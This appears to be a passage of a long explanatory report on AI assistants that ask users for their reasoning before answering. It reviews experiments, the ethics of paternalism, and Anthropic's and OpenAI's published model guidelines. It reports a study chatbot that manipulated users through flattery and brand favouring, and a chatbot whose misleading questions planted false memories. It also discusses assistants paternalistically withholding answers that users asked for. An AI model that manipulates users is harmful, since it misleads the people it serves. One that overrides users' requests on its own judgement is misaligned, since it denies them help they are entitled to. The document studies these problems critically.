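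A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the first result. Accuracy is only 33% for people asked about assumptions, compared with 52% for those asked nothing. The ranking of all four groups is also reversed, as is the comparison between tasks with and without planted errors. Adjustment alone is unlikely to cause all these reversals, and the most likely explanation is that the analysis swapped right and wrong answers. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% for people asked about assumptions and 48% for those asked nothing. Even then, one of the paper's tests finds a reliable difference between these two groups (p = 0.002) and another doesn't (p = 0.33).

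Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a question could work. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. When asked what a step in the plan took for granted, this person noticed that the AI seemed to be relying on information the task did not provide. A specific question can direct attention to a weak point, as VibeCheck's question about state updates may have done for programmers. It can also direct attention to the wrong place, which might explain why the two kinds of question performed so differently.

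Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested more directly whether requiring a written reply helps. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that occasionally tried to manipulate them, for example by flattery or by favouring a particular brand. A separate AI monitored the conversations. People who got no warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those warned at the time followed 53.7%, and those who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%.

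Each group had only about 30 people, so the gap between the two kinds of warning could easily be chance. The result doesn't show that the written reply did harm, but it gives no reason to require one. People had to reply after they had seen both the recommendation and the warning, so the experiment provides little evidence about asking for their judgement beforehand.

People who must reply every time may eventually start answering without thinking. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of the roles AI plays in decision-making, cites some studies in which forcing made people defer to automation more, and mentions the fatigue that doctors develop when software sends them too many alerts. The experiments described here lasted about an hour at most, or covered a few dozen cases, so they can't show how people would respond after months of daily use.

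### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

Doctors' software provides longer-term evidence about requiring a written reason, although the advice came from medical guidelines, not AI. Antibiotics don't help most patients with infections such as acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections*, the plan for a large American trial, argues that ignorance of the guidelines may not be why they do so, in which case more education would change little.

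The trial tested three interventions in 47 primary care practices, which the researchers randomly assigned to receive none, one or several of them. One intervention suggested other treatments. Another sent doctors emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. The third, called accountable justification, asked doctors who were about to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If a doctor typed nothing, the record stated that the doctor had given no justification.

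Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. Over 18 months, unnecessary prescribing fell from about 23% to 5% of visits in practices with the justification prompt, compared with a fall from about 24% to 13% in the control practices. The prompt therefore accounts for roughly 7 of the 18 percentage points. Doctors in the control practices may have prescribed less because they knew researchers were watching, or because prescribing was already declining.

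Leaving out the control group makes such remedies look far more effective than they are. *Nudging Health Care Providers’ Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites a fall from 19.9% to 3.7% as the effect of comparing doctors with their peers. Those figures match the trial's results for the emails, but the rate also fell in the control practices, and subtracting that fall leaves only about 5 of the 16 percentage points.

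A 7-point reduction is valuable, since the prompt is cheap and unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria. But the trial can't show that doctors prescribed less because writing a reason made them think, since they also knew that other people could read it. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature*, which covers software that supports clinical decisions, describes the justification as publicly visible and counts this as a form of social influence. A doctor might know that an antibiotic is unnecessary, intend to prescribe it to satisfy a patient, and then decide not to because the only honest reason would look bad in the record.

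The prompt also made prescribing more work than not prescribing. A doctor in a hurry could avoid the box by choosing another treatment, without reflecting on the case. Unlike VibeCheck's explanation gate, the software did not evaluate the reason, so a doctor determined to prescribe could write almost anything.

The results after the trial fit these explanations better than the idea that doctors had learned to reason differently. A year after the prompts stopped, the rate had risen from about 6% to 10% in the practices that had used them and fallen to about 12% in the control practices, according to a follow-up published in 2017. Most of the advantage had disappeared. The effect of the emails about peers faded less, although those emails had not required doctors to give a reason.

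Researchers could separate the effects of reflection and accountability by asking one group of doctors for a reason that enters the record and another for a reason that nobody else will see. If private reasons worked as well, an AI assistant could provide the same benefit just by asking for them. Otherwise, someone would have to read the answers, which raises questions about workplace surveillance as well as design.

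The extra work of giving a reason also discourages whichever choice requires it. The antibiotic prompt asked for a reason only when doctors wanted to depart from the guidelines, which was sensible because the guidelines were usually right. An AI system that asks for a reason only when users reject its advice would likewise push them towards accepting it, even when it is wrong, and asking only when they accept the advice would push them towards rejecting it. To make users think without favouring either choice, a designer would have to ask for a reason in both cases or ask before showing the advice.

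## Checking claims: AI that asks questions instead of giving verdicts

People also use AI to check what they read, such as a post arguing that violent video games make players dangerous. An assistant can reply with a verdict, which the user may accept too readily. It can instead rephrase the reason for its verdict as a question and let the user decide.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the reasons given, whether or not those reasons are true. Some participants had no help, some got an AI's verdict with an explanation, and some got the same content phrased as a question.

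According to one statement, government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, includes the accompanying question, which is whether the failure of one British bill means that other government actions must fail too. An explanation with the same content would state that it doesn't.

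People who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. Neither Danry and colleagues' abstract nor MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, which describes the same project, reports a gain for valid statements. The questions may therefore have made people more suspicious of valid arguments too, much as cognitive forcing can lead people to reject good advice.

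Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* gives figures for one flawed argument, that violent games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing. Half of the people who read it as a statement thought it was logical, while 70% of those who got a question spotted the fallacy. The figures cover a single item and come from a magazine's summary, which doesn't make clear whether the first group also had an explanation.

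### A hint or the user's own reasoning?

The AI in this experiment was always correct, so its questions never misled anyone. It also did most of the explaining in what MIT Media Lab calls "AI-supported self-explanations", because its questions pointed out the flaw. For example, the question about the British bill identifies the leap from one law to all government action, and the user only has to answer "no". Participants didn't have to write down even that answer.

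The hint can't account for the whole effect, though, because people who got the explanation had the same hint and did worse. The question may have made people think, and they may also have been less inclined to resist a question than a verdict on a divisive subject. Or they may have taken "does it follow that...?" as rhetorical and assumed the answer was no.

A further experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by asking one group the same neutral question about every statement, such as "Does the conclusion follow from the reasons?" If this helped as much as the pointed questions did, the gain would probably come from people's own reasoning. If it helped no more than asking nothing, the gain would depend on the hint in the pointed questions.

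A tutor can also make people supply more of the argument themselves. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, which looks for what is missing from a user's reasoning. Suppose a user thinks a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. LFTutor asks for evidence if the user has given none, then for the assumption that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Once the user's argument is complete, LFTutor argues back.

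This is much closer to self-explanation than Danry's questions were. But Shi and colleagues evaluated LFTutor using simulated students and ratings from 20 people. Their results suggest that it holds better conversations than an ordinary chatbot, but don't show whether its users become better at spotting fallacies.

### When the user doesn't know the answer

Judging an argument's logic doesn't require outside knowledge, but checking a fact usually does. The bill in Danry's example became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the experiment took place. A user could answer the AI's question perfectly without learning this.

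Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, tested questions as a form of advice on factual claims. Their 98 participants each judged 40 claims as true or false. After a first answer, they could ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. For the false claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, the advice in the plain style was the key fact that Knight co-founded Nike. In the Socratic style, it was a question about how Nike and ASICS are connected.

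Participants judged 56% of the claims correctly before advice and 72% after it. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 points, and plain facts also clearly raised it. Socratic questions did not detectably raise accuracy (p = 0.57), although people spent 18 seconds longer on each claim than they did with plain facts. When people changed their answers after reading plain facts, the changes were mostly for the better. After Socratic questions, changes for the better barely outnumbered changes for the worse.

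The ASICS question suggests why. Someone who knows nothing about the two companies can't answer it, and someone who knows a little may be misled, because Knight's first company did sell shoes made by the firm that later became ASICS.

Participants named both Socratic questions and plain facts among the styles that made them reflect most, so feeling reflective was a poor guide to whether the advice had helped. In many comments, participants complained about being asked questions. Socratic questions still ranked in the middle for preference, with no detectable difference from plain facts. Participants particularly disliked a style that offered competing interpretations followed by several questions.

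Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory, for good reasons. Each style covered only five claims, and each claim always came with the same style, so a few hard claims or badly written questions could explain the Socratic result. Participants also couldn't reply to a question and get a follow-up, as they could with a real tutor.

The mix of claims also favoured participants who doubted them. Since 26 of the 40 were false, answering "false" every time would have scored 65%, better than participants did before advice. This may be why even absurd advice, such as a description of noble gases as generous and high-class, raised accuracy by about 18 points.

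### Four weeks of conversations about fake news

People who check claims with an AI will also come across claims when they can't use it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, first released in October 2025, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed each one with a chatbot and judged it again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. The chatbot's main role was to persuade participants by acknowledging their reasons, presenting evidence from web searches and arguing for the correct answer.

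People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, they were 15 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of this decline came from failing to recognise fake items. One participant said of the chatbot's checks, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process."

We can't yet conclude that the chatbot damaged people's judgement, because the study had no comparison group that did the same task without AI. Boredom could also explain the decline, as could harder items, since the researchers divided 49 items among the sessions. Tiredness after the conversations may have contributed too. When people judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, their accuracy fell by only 7 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. Still, the study found no sign that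 the conversations taught them to detect fakes.

Rani and colleagues also used a language model to classify the conversations by 21 kinds of move, such as pointing out flaws in an image or asking guided questions, to see which were associated with better judgement. People whose conversations included guided questions tended to be better at detecting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers suggest that such questions support learning.

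But guided questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people detected fakes before they used the chatbot in each session. The most likely reason is that the chatbot adapted to its users. It had to argue with people who were wrong and reinforce the views of people who were right, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Those people would have done better afterwards regardless of what it asked.

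Questions in earlier sessions could have produced a correlation by improving people's scores at the start of later ones, but those scores did not rise on average over the four weeks. The correlation of 0.29 is also fragile, because the published percentages imply that it is based on 48 cases, only eight of which had no guided questions. Its p-value was 0.047, and researchers who test about 20 kinds of move should expect about one to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

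### Guided reasoning compared with a ready verdict

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to get either guidance or a verdict. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Althea*, using a fact-checking assistant of the same name. One group explored evidence with Althea, which invited them to make a provisional judgement after each piece and to give their reasoning at the end. Another group got a suggested verdict with its sources. A third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, who checked claims by themselves using any websites or tools they liked.

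| What people did | Accuracy straight afterwards | Accuracy on new claims ten days later, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with Althea, no verdict | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Read Althea's verdict and sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Guidance and verdicts worked equally well at first, but neither left people better at judging new claims than reading unrelated news did. Based on the published test results, guidance is unlikely to have a lasting advantage of more than about 6 points over verdicts. This is stronger evidence than Rani's correlation, and it doesn't support the idea that withholding the verdict is enough to build a lasting skill.

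Still, the two versions of Althea may have been less different than they sound. One of the guided version's four tools retrieved professional fact-checks, so people could read a verdict instead of working one out themselves. The messages people typed to Althea had a median length of 35 characters, which is too short for much reasoning. A single short session also gives much less practice than a school course.

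The people who searched for themselves did far better ten days later, and Churina and colleagues conclude that the kind of help that most improves immediate accuracy teaches people the least. They may be right, but the comparison is weak. The self-search group joined later instead of being randomly assigned alongside the others, and only 46% of its members returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. If the most capable or diligent people were most likely to return, the group's score would be inflated. Its members also judged only five claims in the second test, all new, while the others judged ten, half of them old.

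### Questions that lead people astray

A question can suggest something false as easily as something true. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and were then assigned to one of four conditions. In one condition, a chatbot built on a language model asked people questions about the video, five of which were misleading. Immediately afterwards, this group had formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group. Remembering a video is different from judging a claim, but in both cases a person can accept an assumption in a question without examining it.

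People don't always fall for misleading questions. In Sabouri's experiment, one style of adviser was deliberately misleading. For the false claim that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, this adviser mentioned that the production company works mainly in Hollywood and asked whether the series wouldn't be filmed there. Accuracy still rose modestly with this style. But participants were told after every claim whether they had been right, and they could recognise each adviser by its animal picture, so they could learn which one to distrust. Someone checking a post online seldom gets such feedback. The large share of false claims may also have made this style look more effective than it was, as it did with other styles that encouraged doubt.

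An honest assistant can also mislead people if it misjudges an argument. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that looks for fallacies in online comments and generates questions about them. Its language model was 84% accurate on average at detecting fallacies, so about one judgement in six was wrong. Suppose a comment correctly argues that a group must publish its accounts because it is a registered charity and all registered charities must do so. If the software wrongly classified this as a hasty generalisation, it might cast doubt on a sound argument by generating the question, "Does one group have to do something just because others do?"

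A mistaken verdict could do the same, but it at least tells the user what the AI believes, so the user can look for evidence against it. With a leading question, users may think they reached the conclusion by themselves. A more neutral question, such as what would have to be true for the conclusion to follow, makes it harder for the AI to steer users, but is also less helpful to someone who can't find the flaw alone.

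## The paternalism objection: who decides that a user must think first

A user may not want to answer even a fair and useful question. Suppose a bookkeeper with a client on the phone asks an assistant for the monthly payment on a loan, and the assistant responds by asking what the payment depends on. The bookkeeper could probably work this out, and might learn something, but would rather spend the next few minutes on the client. If the assistant insists on a reply, it overrides a decision that was the bookkeeper's to make.

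The paternalism objection applies even if explaining one's reasoning always improves learning, because that wouldn't show that the bookkeeper should learn about loans today. The bookkeeper knows what else they could do with the time, while the assistant has only a one-line request to go on. Even if the bookkeeper is wrong about what is worth learning, they still have some right to make that mistake, since it mostly affects their own life.

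The problem is worse when a company makes a chatbot ask such questions by default, because the company is then deciding how millions of strangers should spend their time. A colleague who won't give a straight answer delays only one person, who can explain that they are in a hurry.

### When asking for reasons is paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: someone's act or omission interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented, and the one interfering does so only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare. Because omissions count, a company can't rebut the objection by saying that its assistant merely declined to answer.

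Many requests for reasoning fail at least one of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. A question that users can skip with one click barely interferes with them. A student who turned on a study mode has consented to its questions. A company that asks for explanations in order to reduce its legal risk isn't acting for its users' good. Dworkin also prefers a definition that doesn't assume paternalism is wrong, so a paternalistic design may still be justified.

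*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists would restrict a choice only if the person did not make it in a substantially voluntary way, for example because they lacked an important fact. Hard paternalists would sometimes restrict voluntary choices too. In John Stuart Mill's classic illustration, someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, a bystander may pull the person back, because nobody wants to fall into the river. Once the person knows about the danger, Mill thought, the decision to risk it is theirs.

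Some people who ask a chatbot for answers may also not know that this can make them do worse later without it. They may think they are missing only the chance to learn one fact. In the Turkish high-school experiment, students who got answers from GPT Base did worse on the exam and didn't notice. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in experiments with 1,222 people, on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of help from an AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

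But this justifies only limited interference, because an assistant, unlike Mill's bystander, nearly always has time to give a warning. It can mention in a sentence that people who get answers straight away often do worse alone afterwards, and offer to work through the problem. If the user still wants the answer, the choice is informed, and a soft paternalist has no further reason to withhold the answer. Doing worse alone also matters less to someone who will never have to do the task unaided. The finding about giving up is more worrying, because a loss of persistence could spread to other tasks. Liu and colleagues warn that such effects might accumulate with daily use, but a study of ten minutes of help can't show whether they do.

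A warning may not help people who know the downsides of rushing and rush anyway. It is hard to say whether a hasty choice is fully voluntary, and a designer who decides too readily that it isn't could justify interfering with almost anything. People who want protection from their own haste can ask for it in advance, which is much less troubling than having a designer impose it.

### Interfering with how people find things out

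Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how people inquire in order to improve what they know or believe. Alvin Goldman drew attention to the practice in 1991 with the example of judges, who keep some evidence from juries because it could lead them to a false conclusion. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends interfering more broadly with people's inquiries for their own epistemic good, without requiring their consent. Under this broader definition, an assistant can interfere by demanding an explanation before it answers, even if it then withholds nothing.

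In Goldman's example, a judge withholds evidence that might mislead the jury. This is a poor model for an assistant that withholds answers, because what the assistant withholds is true. If what is epistemically good for users is having true beliefs, withholding a correct answer makes them worse off, at least for the moment. In Sabouri and colleagues' experiment, plain facts improved people's judgements of claims, while Socratic questions produced no detectable improvement.

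A defender of withholding an answer therefore has to argue that it brings understanding, or truer beliefs later on. Both are good aims, but how much people value them varies from person to person and may vary by subject. Someone might want to understand a diagnosis but only want to be told which insurance form to fill in. Jurors also decide another person's fate, so a court has reasons to restrict what they hear besides the jurors' own good.

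Even if such interference is sometimes right, not everyone is in a position to do it. *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* (Croce, 2018) argues against the view that experts are the best people to interfere. Croce prefers what philosophers call epistemic authorities, who on this model must serve the people who follow them. By that standard, a chatbot isn't qualified to decide who should struggle with a textbook problem just because it can solve every problem in the book. It would also need to know what the person already understands and why they need the answer. A teacher who has taught a pupil for a year knows much of this. A chatbot could learn more of it by remembering earlier conversations, but that would reduce the user's privacy.

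### Nudges and boosts

Designers sometimes reply that they only steer people and leave them free to refuse. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) compares two ways of influencing decisions without force. A nudge steers people toward an option while preserving their freedom of choice, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. A boost aims to improve people's ability to decide for themselves. Teaching patients to restate a risk as a number of people out of 1,000 is a boost, because they can then use the method on any risk they read about.

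A question that users can skip may be a nudge or a boost, depending on whether it steers their behavior or builds their ability to decide for themselves. An explanation gate that they can't turn off is a mandate, because it removes the option of going ahead without explaining, and its designer has to defend it as one.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish boosts from nudges partly by whether their effects are reversible. The effect of a nudge tends to disappear when the nudge is removed, while a skill should remain, so a researcher can look for a boost by taking the tool away. By this test, the prompt that made doctors justify antibiotic prescriptions worked largely like a nudge, since most of its advantage was gone a year after it stopped. The geometry tutor looks more like a boost because its students did better on new kinds of problems, though the experiments didn't establish how long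 the improvement lasted. Althea's guided fact-checking was meant to build skill, but ten days later its users judged new claims no better than people who had read unrelated news.

A successful boost partly answers the objection because it leaves people more able to choose later, including whether to work without the assistant. But it works only if the person cooperates, which a designer can't compel. A user who pads a reply to reach a required word count gets no practice in thinking. Imposing a lesson on an adult who has declined it is also still interference, however much it would teach them.

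### Consent, authority and other people's safety

The simplest justification for asking is that the user agreed to it beforehand. A person who turns on a study mode on Monday may foresee wanting to skip the work on Thursday. If the person then types "just tell me", the assistant faces two conflicting wishes from the same user. The message may be the lapse that the person wanted to prevent, or the person may need a quick answer because they have a bus to catch.

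ChatGPT's study mode avoids this conflict because users can switch it off mid-conversation, so it stays on only while they consent. But this does little to stop them from switching it off in a moment of weakness. A designer could also let users lock the mode for an hour. The user would then have chosen the restriction, though it should cover only what they had in mind. Someone who locked the mode to get hints on calculus, for example, should still get a direct answer about a train timetable.

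Few people may choose a mode that asks for their reasoning before answering, even if it is useful. A company could reach more people by turning the questions on by default and letting them opt out, but failing to change a setting is weak evidence of consent. Someone who must decline a new question before every answer hasn't really opted out, so the opt-out also has to last.

Teachers have a different justification, which doesn't depend on the pupil's agreement. Schools already require children to do exercises they would rather skip, and teachers answer to parents and the school for how they use that power. A teacher can also see that a pupil is stuck and change the assignment. This authority covers schoolwork. It is weaker over university students because they are adults, though they accept a course's rules when they enrol.

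A teacher's authority to require an assistant's questions doesn't make the questions effective. In Sierra Leone, students who started well below average gained almost nothing from Guided Learning, and in Tennessee many pupils didn't use the tutor. A teacher who requires the questions still has to check whether they help that class.

The third justification is that the requirement protects people other than the user. Pritchard (2013) points out that seat belt laws aren't purely paternalistic, because an unbelted back-seat passenger can injure the people in front. Similarly, a hospital can make doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's in order to protect patients. A doctor's preference for a quicker method doesn't settle the matter, because the doctor won't bear most of the harm from a mistake.

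Protecting other people is the strongest reason for overriding an adult's wishes, but a hospital that appeals to patients' safety has to show that decisions get better, not just that doctors think harder or learn more. Cognitive forcing often doesn't improve decisions, because people who catch more of the AI's mistakes may also reject more of its good advice. Patients have no reason to want a rule that slows doctors down without making them more accurate. A hospital could still argue that doctors need practice to cope when the AI fails, but it would then have to test them without the AI.

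### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Both companies have published long descriptions of how they want their models to treat such requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses the document to train them. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

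These aims can conflict when someone relies on Claude for answers. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, might not want to learn how to write it. They treat the situation differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest.

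The bookkeeper who types "just tell me" should therefore normally get the figure. The clause about inference is riskier. A model trained on research like Liu's could learn to treat quick answers as bad for nearly everyone, and start questioning people who never asked to learn anything. Askell and colleagues partly guard against this by telling Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. They also want it to voice any concerns and then respect the user's decision, for example when someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong.

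OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Asking users for their reasoning can make parts of that definition conflict, since it may improve their understanding by disregarding their choice.

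*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. OpenAI allows its models to raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But it says a model that predicts what the user would eventually choose shouldn't act as if the user had already chosen it.

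Anthropic's test of reliance seems to require Claude to predict what a person would endorse. In ordinary cases the two approaches should still lead to much the same behaviour. The model can suggest once that the user try the problem first, and should then give the answer if the user still wants it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches could differ when a user has previously expressed a wish to learn. Suppose someone said last month that they wanted to improve their Spanish, and now asks for a translation and adds "just tell me". Under Anthropic's approach, the earlier remark gives Claude a reason to offer some practice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not let preferences inferred from context override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The user did state the wish to learn, but a model would only be inferring that it applies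 to this translation, so the new instruction should take precedence. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases, and this example would be more instructive.

In March 2026, OpenAI gave a reason for having its models follow instructions. It said that it values human autonomy, and that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The argument applies at least as well to a person's own good. A company that decided which adults ought to understand their loans would also be making a judgement for a great many people. Both companies have a commercial reason to defer to users too, since people who want a quick answer can get one from a competitor.

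Both companies also let someone other than the user decide. Anthropic allows operators, the businesses and individuals who build products with Claude, to prevent users from changing Claude's behaviour. Claude should generally follow a restriction that could plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, and a school has an obvious reason to withhold answers. OpenAI's users also direct the model within limits that developers set. A user who says "just tell me" should therefore get an answer in an ordinary chat but may not get one in a school's app.

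The app should at least make the restriction clear. Askell and colleagues compare an airline's assistant that must not discuss the weather to a new employee, who would tell customers that the subject is off limits. A school's assistant could likewise tell pupils that it can't give answers, so they don't waste time trying to get one.

These documents describe how the models are intended to behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to those intentions, and according to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

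### The same request from four people

Suppose four people each tell an AI assistant that a medicine's dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight and that a child weighs 18 kg. Each asks how much to give and adds "just tell me". The answer is 15 × 18 = 270 mg.

A pupil doing a maths exercise might ask for a medicine dose in an app that the teacher has set to withhold answers. The assistant can reasonably refuse and ask the pupil what "per kilogram" means, because the teacher has authority over the exercise. It should give more help if the pupil stays stuck. But a pupil with a sick brother at home could type the same words. An assistant that must withhold answers should therefore make it easy to say that a question isn't schoolwork, and refer a pupil with a real medical question to an adult or a pharmacist.

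An adult studying for a nursing exam might turn on a study mode and later say "just tell me." The assistant can't tell whether this is a considered change of mind or a lapse. It could remind the student once that the mode is on, offer a hint, and give the answer if the student asks again. A student who wants more resistance could choose a locked mode beforehand.

The third is a nurse in a hospital that requires staff to enter their own figure before they see the AI's. The assistant should follow the rule, since it exists to protect the child. If the nurse enters 27 mg, the mismatch reveals a misplaced decimal point before anyone gives the medicine. But the AI will almost never get this multiplication wrong, so its errors are more likely to come from the data it was given. If someone recorded 18 pounds as 18 kilograms, the nurse will catch the error only by going back to the scales or the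 chart instead of copying the number on the screen. The hospital should design the rule around that check and let staff bypass the rule in an emergency.

The last is a parent in an ordinary chat. Nobody with authority over the parent has asked for questions, and the parent hasn't agreed to any, so the assistant should answer straight away. The child's safety is a good reason to show the multiplication and advise the parent to check the dose and the maximum on the label, but not to quiz the parent first.

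### Slow writers and recorded reasoning

Requiring every user to explain their reasoning takes more time from some people than from others, a difference that an average would hide. Suppose an assistant requires a 40-word explanation. Someone who composes 40 words a minute needs one minute, while someone who writes slowly, or in a second language, might manage ten words a minute and need four. Over seven explanations, about as many as VibeCheck required of each programmer, the slower writer spends an extra 21 minutes.

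Grading can add to the burden if the grader mistakes clumsy language for weak reasoning. A programmer who writes "wait for database, so list is same" has given the reason for the wait and deserves to pass. Designers can reduce the problem by accepting spoken answers, answers in other languages or choices from a list. In the geometry tutor, students who picked theorems from a glossary did as well on transfer problems as those who typed explanations, so an easier form of reply needn't mean less learning. Exempting people who find writing hard is a worse solution if they have to disclose a disability to qualify.

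Written reasoning also reveals more about a person than a finished answer does. A nurse who explains a wrong method for calculating a dose leaves a record of not knowing the right one, which a correct answer of 270 mg would not show. A tutor needs that information to help, but the nurse never agreed to let a manager use it a year later when deciding on a promotion.

OpenAI now has a principle called contextual integrity for related cases. Information that is appropriate in a private reply may be out of place in a message to someone else. KIberblick describes an example in which a user has told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. OpenAI also wants its models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. By that rule, an assistant that saw one failed calculation shouldn't treat "can't do ratios" as something the nurse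 admitted.

Such principles govern how a model uses what it remembers. They don't stop a school or an employer from storing and reading the conversations, and KIberblick advises teams to set their own rules for what belongs in an assistant's memory. An employer that wants honest explanations has a practical reason to restrict who can read them, since people who expect their manager to read their reasoning may write whatever looks safest. But requiring a reason may work partly because others can read it, as may have been true for the doctors who had to justify prescribing antibiotics.
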